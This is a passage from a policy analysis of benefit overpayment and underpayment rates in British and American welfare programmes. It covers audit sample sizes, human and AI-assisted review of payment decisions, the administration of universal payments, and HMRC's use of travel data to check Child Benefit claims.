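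The United States already uses bank data in this way, and its experience suggests that the timing of a check matters as much as access to the data. Since 2011 the Social Security Administration (SSA) has searched for applicants' bank accounts before paying Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a means-tested benefit for people who are old, blind or disabled. It searches again when it periodically reviews their eligibility. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in *The Social Security Administration's Compliance with the Payment Integrity Information Act* (2026) that 78% of the overpayments linked to bank accounts in fiscal year 2024, or about $1.9 billion, arose from changes after those checks. The inspectors had recommended in 2023 that the agency study more frequent searches, but it had not finished the study by July 2026.

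More frequent searches would probably catch more errors, but the government would regularly look into the accounts of millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Somebody would also have to oversee the searches. Programme A avoids both problems because it does not depend on what anyone has in the bank.

Still, the rule alone does not determine the error rate. Universal Credit overpayments rose from 9.4% of spending in 2019-20 to 14.7% in 2021-22, after DWP suspended some checks to handle a surge in claims during the pandemic. They fell to 8.5% after DWP restored the checks and added new ones. Pension Credit overpayments rose from 4.2% in 2018-19 to 10.0% in 2025-26. Neither benefit became much simpler or more complicated in those years, so the amount of checking and changes in people's behaviour must explain much of the movement in these rates.

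Checking has its limits, though. The head of the National Audit Office has declined to give DWP's benefit spending a clean audit opinion for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error, although he excludes the State Pension from this criticism. He now thinks that getting the rate below 1% would be "unfeasible under the current benefits system approved by Parliament". The National Audit Office says it would probably take either a fundamental redesign or much more intensive and expensive controls. DWP's more modest target is to reduce overpayments from 3.2% of spending to 2.8% by 2028-29, on a slightly wider measure that includes old tax credits.

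### Whether the State Pension is a fair comparison

A government that replaced Universal Credit with a universal payment could not expect overpayments to fall from 8.5% to the State Pension's 0.2%. The State Pension is not universal, since it depends on contributions, and its recipients are an unusually stable group. A new job or partner does not normally reduce it once someone has started to draw it. Working-age families move house, have children and go abroad more often, and some of those changes would affect payments even under Programme A. Child Benefit, which is more like Programme A, has an overpayment rate of 2.0%.

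Pension Credit is a better comparison than Universal Credit because its claimants are in the same age group as people who draw the State Pension. Its overpayment rate is still 50 times as high as the State Pension's. Age doesn't easily explain the difference, so much of it probably comes from the facts Pension Credit requires about savings, income and time abroad. The comparison is imperfect because Pension Credit claimants are poorer.

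The State Pension's calculation is not especially simple either. An award can combine several components from older pension schemes, each with its own conditions. The overpayment rate is probably so low because most of the facts are settled before the first payment and the government keeps the records itself. A rule can use many facts of this kind without causing much overpayment.

Mistakes in government records can go unnoticed for decades. Between 1978 and 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection let people who had spent time at home caring for children or others get a full basic pension with fewer qualifying years. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, was supposed to enter this protection on their National Insurance records. It never did so for some people, who reached pension age with gaps in their records and received too little.

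According to the Department for Work and Pensions, these omissions account for about £6 in every £10 that pensioners lose through errors in their National Insurance records. The protection depended partly on Child Benefit records, so, as in the Dutch case, one agency's mistake passes into another agency's decisions. A mother could receive the correct Child Benefit every week for 16 years and still get too small a pension.

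The pensioner may not know that anything is missing, and recalculating her pension from the same record would not reveal it. Before the year ending March 2022, DWP's reviews of the State Pension could miss similar errors because reviewers used only information the department already held and did not contact pensioners. When they began contacting pensioners, they found new types of error. DWP and the tax authority are now inviting people who may have lost out to apply for a correction.

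DWP has gaps in its knowledge of overpayments too. Its reviewers do not check pensioners who live abroad, so its statisticians assume that British error rates apply to them and add an allowance for pensions that are still paid after an unreported death. They calculated that allowance in 2006 from a 2004 exercise and plan to replace it when they have better data.

### Why disability awards appear so accurate

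Personal Independence Payment has the lowest share of incorrect claims in the British table, although its awards depend on judgement more than those of any other benefit listed. This may be only weak evidence against fixed rules, because a reviewer can't record an error without knowing what the right award would have been, and that is harder to establish when the award depends on judgement.

The Department for Work and Pensions calls it an "award determination" error when a case manager makes an incorrect award based on the needs the claimant declared. A reviewer can identify such an error if the rules clearly entitled the claimant to more, but has little ground for calling an award wrong where careful assessors could disagree. A low measured error rate may therefore mean that officials judge well, or that the standard allows so many answers that few count as errors.

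Disability Living Allowance, an older benefit that now takes new claims only for children, shows how uncertain such figures can be. DWP's underpayments rose from 1.0% of spending on the benefit to 2.3% in two years, and the latest figure came entirely from award determination errors. The equivalent rate for Personal Independence Payment was 0.2%. Case managers may have become worse at their work, or reviewers may have become stricter, but the statistics don't show which.

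The headline overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment leaves out £1,030 million of overpayments, more than the £660 million it includes. The omitted money went to people whose condition had improved so gradually that DWP would not expect them to have known when to report it. The law treats such awards as correct until DWP reassesses the claimant, so it makes sense not to blame anyone. But an overseer who wants to know whether payments match people's present needs should count these overpayments, which raise the rate from 2.3% to 5.9%.

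Universal Credit has a similar gap. Around 2 million households receive an extra amount because ill health limits their ability to work, and DWP does not review whether they still qualify. It estimates that a review would find about £610 million in overpayments that, again, are not the claimants' fault.

Many disabled people also receive too little. The National Audit Office reports that about one in ten people on Personal Independence Payment get less than they could because they have not told DWP that their condition has worsened. Together they miss out on about £950 million a year. DWP calls this "unfulfilled eligibility" and leaves it out of the fraud and error figures, since claimants are not legally entitled to the higher amount until they ask for it.

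Overpayments, excluded overpayments, underpayments and unfulfilled eligibility together come to about 9.5% of spending on Personal Independence Payment, about 11% on Universal Credit (including the estimate for its health element) and only about 0.5% on the State Pension. With all of these counted, the disability benefit looks much more like Universal Credit than like the State Pension, even though it has no means test. Like Universal Credit, it depends on facts that change after the award and that the claimant has to report.

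Even this wider measure misses people whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrongly turned away, because reviewers sample only claims in payment. DWP has tested how much this could matter for Personal Independence Payment. If refused claims had the same error rate as paid ones, underpayments would rise by only £8.4 million. If everyone refused had appealed, and had won as often as those who do appeal, underpayments would rise by about £305 million, more than four times the published £70 million. DWP considers this second case implausible, since people with strong claims are presumably more likely to appeal. The range is wide because nobody reviews a random sample of refusals.

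### Three benefits run by one American agency

American figures make it possible to compare benefits that the same agency, the Social Security Administration (SSA), pays and the same unit reviews. Each month, SSA staff interview a random sample of recipients and check every fact that affects their payment except the medical ones. Because the reviews leave out medical judgement, the figures don't capture all errors, but they are useful for comparing the other facts.

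The latest estimates from the Social Security Administration, for fiscal year 2025, are as follows.

| Programme | Total paid | Overpaid | Underpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors' benefits | $1.4 trillion | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| Disability Insurance | $149.7 billion | 1.86% | 0.13% |
| Supplemental Security Income | $65.7 billion | 10.57% | 2.07% |

Retirement and survivors' benefits depend mainly on age, family relationships and past earnings, and their overpayment rate is close to that of the British State Pension. The rate for SSI is close to that of Pension Credit. Under federal rules, an agency should keep overpayments, underpayments and payments it cannot verify below 10% of a programme's spending. SSI failed that test in the inspectors' latest audit, and such payments made up more than 12% of its spending in the 2025 estimates.

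The middle row is the most informative for judging means tests. Disability Insurance supports people who can no longer do substantial work and have paid enough contributions. SSI also supports many disabled people, but it takes account of their savings, income and living arrangements. The reviews ignore medical questions for both programs, so disagreements over who is disabled cannot explain the gap between 1.86% and 10.57%. SSI recipients are also poorer and include children and older people, but the leading causes of SSI overpayments are money in bank accounts, wages, and help in kind, such as a free place to live, all of which the means test has to take into account.

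Disability Insurance has no general means test, but recipients can lose their payments if they earn too much. Unreported or unprocessed work is the program's leading cause of error. A single eligibility rule that depends on current earnings is apparently enough to produce an overpayment rate about 15 times that of retirement benefits.

A single unusual case can distort the smaller figures. The estimated underpayment rate for retirement and survivors' benefits rose from 0.04% to 0.21% in a year, but one case in the sample accounted for three-quarters of the estimate. But the gap between 0.12% and 10.57% is much too large for one such case to explain.

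As in Britain, the agency itself causes most of the error in the simpler benefit. The Social Security Administration attributes about $1.6 billion of the $1.7 billion in retirement and survivors' overpayments to administrative errors within its control. For Disability Insurance, it attributes $1.5 billion of $2.8 billion to such errors.

Legislators can remove the need to check a fact by repealing the rules that depend on it. Until 2025, two provisions reduced Social Security benefits for people who also had a pension from work outside the system, as some state and local government employees do. The Social Security Administration had to find out about these pensions, and it sometimes got the reduction wrong. Congress repealed both provisions in January 2025, so the agency no longer needs to know about the pensions to calculate these benefits, but it has to pay the recipients more.

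## Auditing payments before and after they are made

Legislators rarely repeal a condition just because it is hard to check, so agencies have to look for incorrect payments. Checking payments before they are made can prevent losses, while checking them afterwards shows how large the losses are. In both cases there are too many payments for people to investigate them all, so auditors rely on samples.

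### How many cases an auditor has to read

To estimate the share p of payments that are wrong, to within a margin d and with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

1.96²p(1 − p)/d²

cases. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong under Programme A and 21% under Programme B. Estimating each rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 cases for A and 6,400 for B. The auditor doesn't know p in advance and has to start from a guess, such as last year's rate.

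The formula leaves out the total number of claims because it hardly matters unless the auditor reads a large share of them. A sample of a thousand Dutch tax decisions would be only about one in ten thousand of the total, but it would be enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within about 0.9 percentage points. A machine that makes ten times as many decisions as an office of clerks therefore doesn't need ten times as many auditors.

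Programme A's advantage depends on the kind of precision the auditor wants. A margin of one point around 2% is crude, since the true rate could be 1% or 3%. To estimate each rate to within a tenth of its own value, the auditor would need about 18,800 cases for A but only 1,450 for B, because errors are much rarer under A. A finance ministry will probably prefer the fixed margin, since a percentage point of spending costs the same whichever programme loses it. An auditor who wants to know whether A's few errors are becoming more common would have to review many more cases.

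Auditors also need to know whether a particular fault exists at all. If it affects a share q of cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of cases, an auditor who checks 299 cases at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected case. For a fault that affects one case in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000, although such a fault would still affect 2,300 of the 23 million people DWP serves. An auditor who wants the same assurance about several groups needs 299 cases from each, or 5,980 for 20 groups. This can be worth the expense because some faults, like the one in the French family benefits program, affect only one small group.

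These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they miss half the examples, the 299 cases become 598.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

Suppose officers pay a million families once a year and have a 1% chance of getting each payment wrong, independently of the others. About 10,000 payments will be wrong every year, some too high and some too low. Now suppose a program makes the payments instead, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update contains a fault that makes every payment wrong. The long-run average error rate is still 1%, but the errors all fall in about one year in 100, when all million families get the wrong amount.

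The program's errors are correlated, so if one payment is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. This makes a shared fault easier to find and fix. An auditor who traces one bad payment to a line of code can search for every other payment that used it, but must find officers' unrelated mistakes one at a time. Until someone finds the fault, though, it does far more harm than one officer's mistake.

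Correlation also limits what an auditor can conclude from a good result. A random sample of last year's payments gives a sound estimate for last year, but it may be a poor guide to next year if someone has changed the program since. As Claude's unannounced changes showed, an agency that uses a supplier's model may not know about a change. It would be sensible to hold back each large payment run until people have checked a few hundred of its payments, although checking one would be enough to reveal a fault that affected everybody.

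The hardest faults to find are those that affect everyone in a small group. Programme B has more branches where these faults can occur. A misread exception for money in trusts, for example, might make every payment to families with trusts wrong but rarely show up in a national sample. Programme A has fewer branches, so a coding mistake is more likely to affect a large share of recipients and be obvious.

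Finding a fault does not guarantee that the agency will act on it. Michigan's MiDAS system, built to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. According to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision switched the system on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Checking a sample of accusations would have taken little work. If even one accusation in ten was false, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95% chance of including a false one. Dedyaev thinks the decisive question is who is harmed by such errors. An agency has less reason to look for them when they harm the people it accuses rather than the agency itself.

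### Waiting for complaints

An overseer can also wait for people to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how Congress supervises government agencies, compares routine inspection to police patrols and reliance on complaints to fire alarms. Patrols take a lot of work because the overseer has to look for trouble, while an overseer that relies on complaints has little to do until one arrives. Congress could therefore rely on complaints without neglecting its duty.

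An agency that relied only on complaints would hear about its underpayments but very little about its overpayments. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, draw on a 2003 analysis by Canice Prendergast, who pointed out that clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit but not when the official wrongly grants one. Students likewise tend to dispute a teaching assistant's marking when it is too harsh but not when it is too generous.

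Recipients of a flat payment know the right amount, so they can check it themselves, but less reliably than supporters of flat payments sometimes suggest. A mother of two who receives £180 under Programme A knows that she is £20 short. If she receives £220, she also knows that something is wrong, but she has a reason to keep quiet. So does a parent who still gets £100 for a child who has moved abroad. People who have never heard of the programme do no checking at all.

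The claim holds up better for faults that affect many families, even when they favour the recipient. Suppose only one overpaid family in a thousand would report the mistake. The agency would almost certainly not hear about a single overpayment, but if a fault overpaid 10,000 families, the chance of at least one report would be well over 99%. Under Programme B, families may not realise that £60 should have been £35, so a fault of the same size could go unreported. Recipients of flat payments are therefore good at noticing the large, correlated errors that automation can cause, but much less useful for finding individual overpayments.

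Officials also have to deal with complaints. Cameron and Gordon describe research on judges who dissent so often that a higher court starts to ignore them. AI could cause the same problem in benefits by making complaints so easy to write that officials start to ignore them. A short rule helps because an official can settle a complaint about the number of children much faster than one about a hardship payment. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon likewise find that voters can rely on a challenger's warnings only if checking them takes almost no effort.

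Appeals give a similarly selective picture. *Auditing Executive Discretion* (Cuéllar, 2006) argues that governments should audit random samples of officials' discretionary decisions and publish the results, because the cases that reach court are unrepresentative. Courts also tend to scrutinize every case of a given type equally, so close scrutiny takes a lot of resources. An auditor can examine a few hundred decisions closely and leave the rest alone. Cuéllar found that American federal audit bodies almost never did this. For Programme B's hardship payments, such an audit could at least show whether similar families got similar amounts, including families that never appealed.

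### Why approving each case often fails

Many laws rely instead on a person approving or reviewing individual decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

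Green finds little evidence that any of these protections works reliably. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. When officials have real discretion, they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Requiring officials to understand the algorithm may not help either, because explanations can make people trust its wrong answers more.

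Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it does a job better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, persists even after training. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, for which an official cannot look up the right answer. Under Programme A, by contrast, an officer can check a payment by counting the children and multiplying by £100. But a second program can do the same calculation faster, and its accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. Case-by-case approval therefore adds little to the arithmetic under A, and under B it is least reliable for judging hardship, where people most want it.

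Officers may defer even more to software that applies fixed rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends benefit decisions to caseworkers, who have the final say. Caseworkers might trust it because it appears simply to implement the law. They may also be short of time, and agreeing takes less work because those who depart from its advice may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. The study identified these risks by mapping the system and did not observe actual failures.

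An agency can reduce this imbalance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the agency make officers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's, require them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and audit a sample of the cases where they agreed. Green also thinks asking for a preliminary decision is promising, but doubts that better training and design can solve the whole problem.

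Spending two minutes approving each of a million decisions would take about 33,000 staff hours. In the same time, staff could investigate more than 16,000 randomly chosen cases for two hours each, well above the 6,400 needed for Programme B. The investigations would correct only the errors in the sample, unless they exposed a common fault, but the agency would learn how often its system was wrong, which it may not learn from two-minute approvals.

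Green's other objection is that requiring a human to approve decisions can shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who clicked "approve". After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that any human checks work, and to get public approval before using it.

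### The audit of American food benefits

Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households that receive SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). In fiscal year 2024 they ignored payment errors of $56 or less. They also record the cause of each error, so they can distinguish faults that affect many cases from individual slips. Possible causes include programming errors and faulty "mass changes", which are updates that a computer applies to many cases at once.

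The payment error rate adds overpayments to underpayments and divides the sum by total benefits. A state that overpaid $5 and underpaid $3 in every $100 would have a rate of 8%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme at federal level, reported a national rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The rate was 10.93% the year before, and USDA (2025) noted that it does not measure fraud. News From The States reported that only nine states were below 6%.

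States with rates of 6% or more are due to start paying a share of benefit costs in October 2027. The share will be 5% for rates below 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026). States with rates of 13.33% or more get extra time, so for a while a state could be better off with a rate of 13.4% than 13.2%. A bipartisan farm bill unveiled on 6 December 2026 would postpone cost sharing until fiscal year 2030, according to Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

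Checking an error rate against a sharp threshold can require a very large sample. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 5.9%. The earlier formula is only a rough guide here, because SNAP's rate measures dollars rather than cases, but it suggests that a sample of 1,000 cases would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, and that estimating the rate to within a tenth of a point would take over 200,000. USDA had not issued rules for the new charges by October, and the Congressional Research Service assumed that it would use the estimate without allowing for the margin of error.

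The law softens this a little by letting states use the lower of their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first year. With samples of 1,000, a state whose true rate was 6.5% in both years would have about a 25% chance of scoring below 6% in any one year, but a 45% chance of doing so at least once, which could save it a great deal of money through luck.

The auditors' independence is also a concern, because they work for the state that may have to pay. As in Britain, the sample leaves out refused claims, so wrongly refusing a family does not raise the error rate. A state under pressure to reach 6% could appear more accurate by being stricter with doubtful claims.

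### A simulation of AI-assisted checks

States can also lower the rate by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but they don't have enough staff to check every case. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing what to check. A risk model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, but does not identify where the error might be. A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

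The simulation used SNAP's own audit records. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024. The simulation generated the flags from errors auditors had already found, using assumed success rates, rather than having a language model read any files.

| Assumption | Ordinary check | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes per category, such as earned income | 5 minutes per flag |
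| Chance that the reviewer corrects a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that AI flags an error visible in the file | Does not apply | 80% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | Does not apply | 80% |
| Errors from undeclared income | Reviewer may find them | AI cannot see them |

Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. These costs cover reviewers' time at $40 an hour, minus a federal contribution, and exclude building the software and correcting the errors.

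Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour will correct nearly eight errors if 80% of the flags are real and the reviewer corrects 80% of those. An ordinary reviewer can check six categories an hour and would correct only three errors even if every category contained one, which most don't.

Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places. But the ratio fell to 4.2 when flags took twice as long to check, to 3.5 when ordinary checks took half as long, and to 2.8 when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time. Changing several assumptions at once could lower the ratio further. The time allowed for ordinary checks also looks generous. The simulation would allow 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, while experienced caseworkers in one state that the paper cites checked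 both in under five minutes a case, though a quicker check may also miss more.

The simulation also did not vary the share of flags that point to real errors. If only 20% did, a reviewer would correct about two errors an hour instead of nearly eight, and many more families might have to send extra documents or wait longer for food. The public data exclude households that auditors found ineligible, which makes most states' starting rates lower than their official ones and the 6% target easier to reach.

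Checking a specific discrepancy takes less time than searching a file for one. That finding is more reliable than the seven-to-one ratio, which is not a forecast. Chohlas-Wood says it is still an open question whether AI can identify SNAP errors reliably enough. A state could begin to answer it by comparing a model's flags with auditors' findings on the same files.

### Do AI reviewers weaken the case for simple rules?

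Auditing by language models weakens part of the case for simple rules. If a model can cheaply compare payslips, rent bills and calculations with a long set of rules, complicated arithmetic becomes less of a burden for the overseer. A means test without discretion benefits most, because its mistakes leave evidence in the file. A model could check every deduction under Programme B but would have little to check under Programme A.

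The simulation also suggests that the information in the file limits what flags can achieve. When Chohlas-Wood let the AI flag every error visible in the file, instead of 80% of them, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone brought below 6% rose only from 19 to 21. When the AI could also detect information that applicants had left out or got wrong, the number rose to all 27, even with the detection rate back at 80%. To detect these omissions and mistakes, even a better model would need access to bank records or employers' data, which would reduce applicants' privacy.

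AI reviewers would therefore help most where the agency causes the errors, and least where claimants leave out information. California seems closer to the first case, since AI flags alone quickly brought its error rate below 6% in the simulation. In Massachusetts, the AI reviewers ran out of visible errors before reaching the target. Universal Credit is probably closer to Massachusetts, because most of its overpayments come from undeclared earnings, partners and savings, which Programme A doesn't collect information on.

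Somebody also has to audit the AI reviewer. Suppose a system gets 2% of payments wrong and a reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. If the two fail independently, 0.4% of payments will still be wrong after the review. If they use the same model and misapply the same clause, the reviewer could miss every error and leave the full 2% of payments wrong. The simulation assumes that each visible error has its own independent chance of being flagged. In practice, a model that misapplies the rules on housing deductions might miss thousands of similar errors.

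People should therefore check a random sample of the cases that the AI did not flag, and decide what each payment ought to be before they see the AI's conclusion. For each version of the model, a sample of 299 cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error found in 1% of unflagged cases. If the supplier changed the model every month, that would come to 3,588 cases a year. A large agency can afford this, but the reviewers would have to interview claimants and look for information outside the file, or they would miss the same undeclared income as the AI.

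SNAP's existing audit could do this job because it samples payments after any AI review. It would stop working as a check if state auditors relied on the same model, because they would overlook the errors the model had missed. A state's measured error rate could then fall below 6%, letting the state avoid paying a share of the benefits, without its payments becoming any more accurate.

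## The checks a universal programme still needs

Programme A requires no information about earnings, savings or partners, and some supporters of universal payments conclude that such schemes would need almost no administration. *The political feasibility of a Citizen's Income in the UK*, an opinion article from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), argues for a citizen's income, or basic income, paid to every individual with no means test and no duty to work. The article argues that the payment would be "extremely simple to administer", easy to computerise, and free of fraud and payment errors.

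De Wispelaere and Stirton (2012), in *A disarmingly simple idea?*, reply that a basic income still needs a register of everyone eligible, payment methods that reach them all, and a way to check whether the money arrived.

### Registers, payment channels and oversight

Without a means test, an agency has fewer people to exclude, but it still has to find everyone who is eligible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Three Practical Hurdles to a Universal Basic Income* (2015), a blog post about the 2012 article, uses Britain's proposed identity cards to illustrate the cost of building a register from nothing. In the 2000s, the British government first estimated that the cards would cost about £5.6 billion. Later independent estimates ranged from £10 billion to £20 billion.

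Existing lists are cheaper but have gaps. Social security registers work well for people born in the country, but those who arrive later usually have to apply for a number, and some never do. Electoral rolls leave out eligible voters who have not registered. Programme A could start from the register of births, but it would then miss a child who arrived from abroad at age four and keep paying for one who had left the country.

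Auditors also struggle to find people missing from the register. A sample of payments cannot include a family that receives none, so auditors need a second list kept for another purpose, such as school rolls. If 950 out of 1,000 children picked at random from school rolls are on the payment register, the register covers about 95% of schoolchildren. That estimate will be too high if families missing from one list tend to be missing from the other, which seems likely for recent migrants. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2004), in *The Administration of Universal Grants*, recommend this kind of cross-checking, and accept that it gives up some of the administrative simplicity that makes universal payments attractive.

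Getting money to everyone on the list is a separate problem. The tax system already handles payments for many adults, but people outside formal work may not file a return, and a yearly tax credit is little help to someone who has to buy food every week. Bank transfers do not reach people without accounts. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite figures for Birmingham in the early 1990s, when five of the city's 39 wards had no bank or building society branch and another six had one each. Those 11 wards held about 28% of the population. Branches matter less now that people can bank online, but even if an agency runs several payment channels, they may all miss the same people. A homeless person, for example, may be unable to receive a letter, open an account or collect a payment card.

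Overseers can again either inspect cases routinely ("police patrols") or rely on complaints ("fire alarms"). Routine inspections covering a whole population would bring back the inspectors that a basic income was supposed to make unnecessary. Relying on complaints works only if people trust the office that handles them. A family worried about its immigration status might rather lose £100 a month than draw attention to itself.

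These checks do not make a universal payment harder to run than a means-tested one, which needs a register, a payment channel and oversight as well as information about income. De Wispelaere and Stirton agree that less selective schemes are generally easier to administer. But they argue that the administrative burden does not fall steadily as a scheme becomes more universal, because even a small departure from paying everyone can bring back a lot of work.

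### What one added condition does

In the 1990s, the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" because he thought an unconditional payment would struggle to win political support. It would have no means test, but recipients would have to contribute to society, for example by working, looking for work, studying, volunteering or caring for someone. People too ill or disabled to work would also qualify. In *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007) tried to write this condition as a rule and came up with three versions.

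The first version pays anyone who spends at least ten hours a week on one of a few listed activities, such as a job, a university course or caring for a parent, child or spouse. It is easy to understand and, once the facts are known, easy to apply. But it leaves out a woman who looks after an elderly neighbour, and it gives people a reason to set up dubious charities and courses to qualify.

The second pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". This is close to what Atkinson wanted, but an officer or a language model would have to decide which activities society values.

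The third version adds a long table of approved jobs, courses, voluntary posts and kinds of care. The table settles more cases in advance, but few people would know what was in it. Claimants would depend on what caseworkers told them, so caseworkers would in practice regain some of the discretion the table was meant to remove.

Software weakens the objection to the long table, since a rule engine can search ten thousand entries as easily as ten. But the agency still has to establish the facts. It can check employment against payroll data and enrolment against university records, but no record shows who gets an old man dressed every morning. For that, it would have to inspect people's homes or take their word for it.

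A government could barely enforce the condition, which would make the scheme effectively a basic income. It could count only activities that leave good records, mainly jobs and courses, which would bring the scheme close to workfare, where benefits are tied to work or training. Or it could enforce the broad condition properly and accept the expense and intrusion. De Wispelaere and Stirton call this a trilemma, and think the coalition behind the proposal would break up over it. They draw on research on other welfare schemes to explain why the extra work arises, but do not estimate how much there would be or what each option would cost.

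### Child Benefit and the travel records

Child Benefit is Britain's closest equivalent to Programme A. In 2024-25 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) spent £13.3 billion on it, and around 6.9 million families receive it, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Families can claim it whatever their income, but the tax system takes back some or all of it from higher earners. HMRC calls it a "fairly simple" benefit, yet estimated that fraud and error led to £270 million of overpayments that year, or 2.0% of spending. These overpayments were part of the reason the head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts.

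The few conditions that remain cause most of these errors. Payments continue after a teenager leaves education, a child goes to live with someone else or the family moves abroad. HMRC checks births, residence and immigration status before the first payment, but may then have no contact with the family until the child is 16. Because parents have so little to report, HMRC gets few chances to notice a change.

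To find families who had left the country, HMRC used passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before people travel. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the records showed only planned travel and could not establish where anyone lived. So experienced staff first looked in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn, for signs that claimants still had jobs in Britain. This check cleared 527 people, and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It judged 61% of them ineligible, and estimated that a full programme would save £366 million over five years.

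Because the sample was random, it also gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. The 2,245 ineligible claims were about 1.1% of the sample. The same share of all families would be about 77,000, and at the average award of some £1,900 a year they would receive about £150 million. A single remaining condition would then account for more than half of all estimated fraud and error in Child Benefit. This estimate may well be too high, since HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. HMRC had originally put the losses at £10 million to £30 million a year, which it called conservative.

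### What changed in the rollout

HMRC began the full programme in August 2025. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, and each time it suspended the family's payments straight away.

HMRC no longer checked for employment first. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Reading payroll records takes judgement because, for example, a company director can be on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after it had suspended the family's payments. In the pilot, the check had cleared 13% of the matches HMRC investigated, so HMRC could have expected to suspend payments to about 3,000 families with evidence of a job in Britain if it moved the check. The actual number was 5,327.

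The travel data also covered the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. A long absence several years earlier could now trigger an enquiry, and some of the absences dated from before the child was born. HMRC had not planned the longer period and found out only after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants who matched was much the same as in the pilot and so did not reveal the change.

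The residence condition has exceptions, including some for people who moved to Europe and have rights under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to apply these exceptions, so it sent a 14-page letter with 73 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever their nationality. The pilot's form had 14 questions. HMRC believes that most of the families received the longer letter, which it never tested.

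Families also had to send HMRC travel tickets, a letter from the child's school, a summary of medical records and three months' bank statements. Child Benefit does not depend on how much money a family has in the bank, but parents had to send the statements to prove where they lived.

Gaps in the travel data that the pilot had not exposed caused other problems. The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open land border. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. Some people had cancelled a holiday.

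The National Audit Office compared the results of the two stages, counting every match that HMRC investigated.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by employment check before suspension | 527 (13%) | 0 |
| Cleared by employment check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
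| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the first rollout, 59% of the families were either eligible or cleared by the employment check. For every ten ineligible claims HMRC found, it stopped payments to about six families who were eligible or cleared in the pilot, and about 16 in the rollout.

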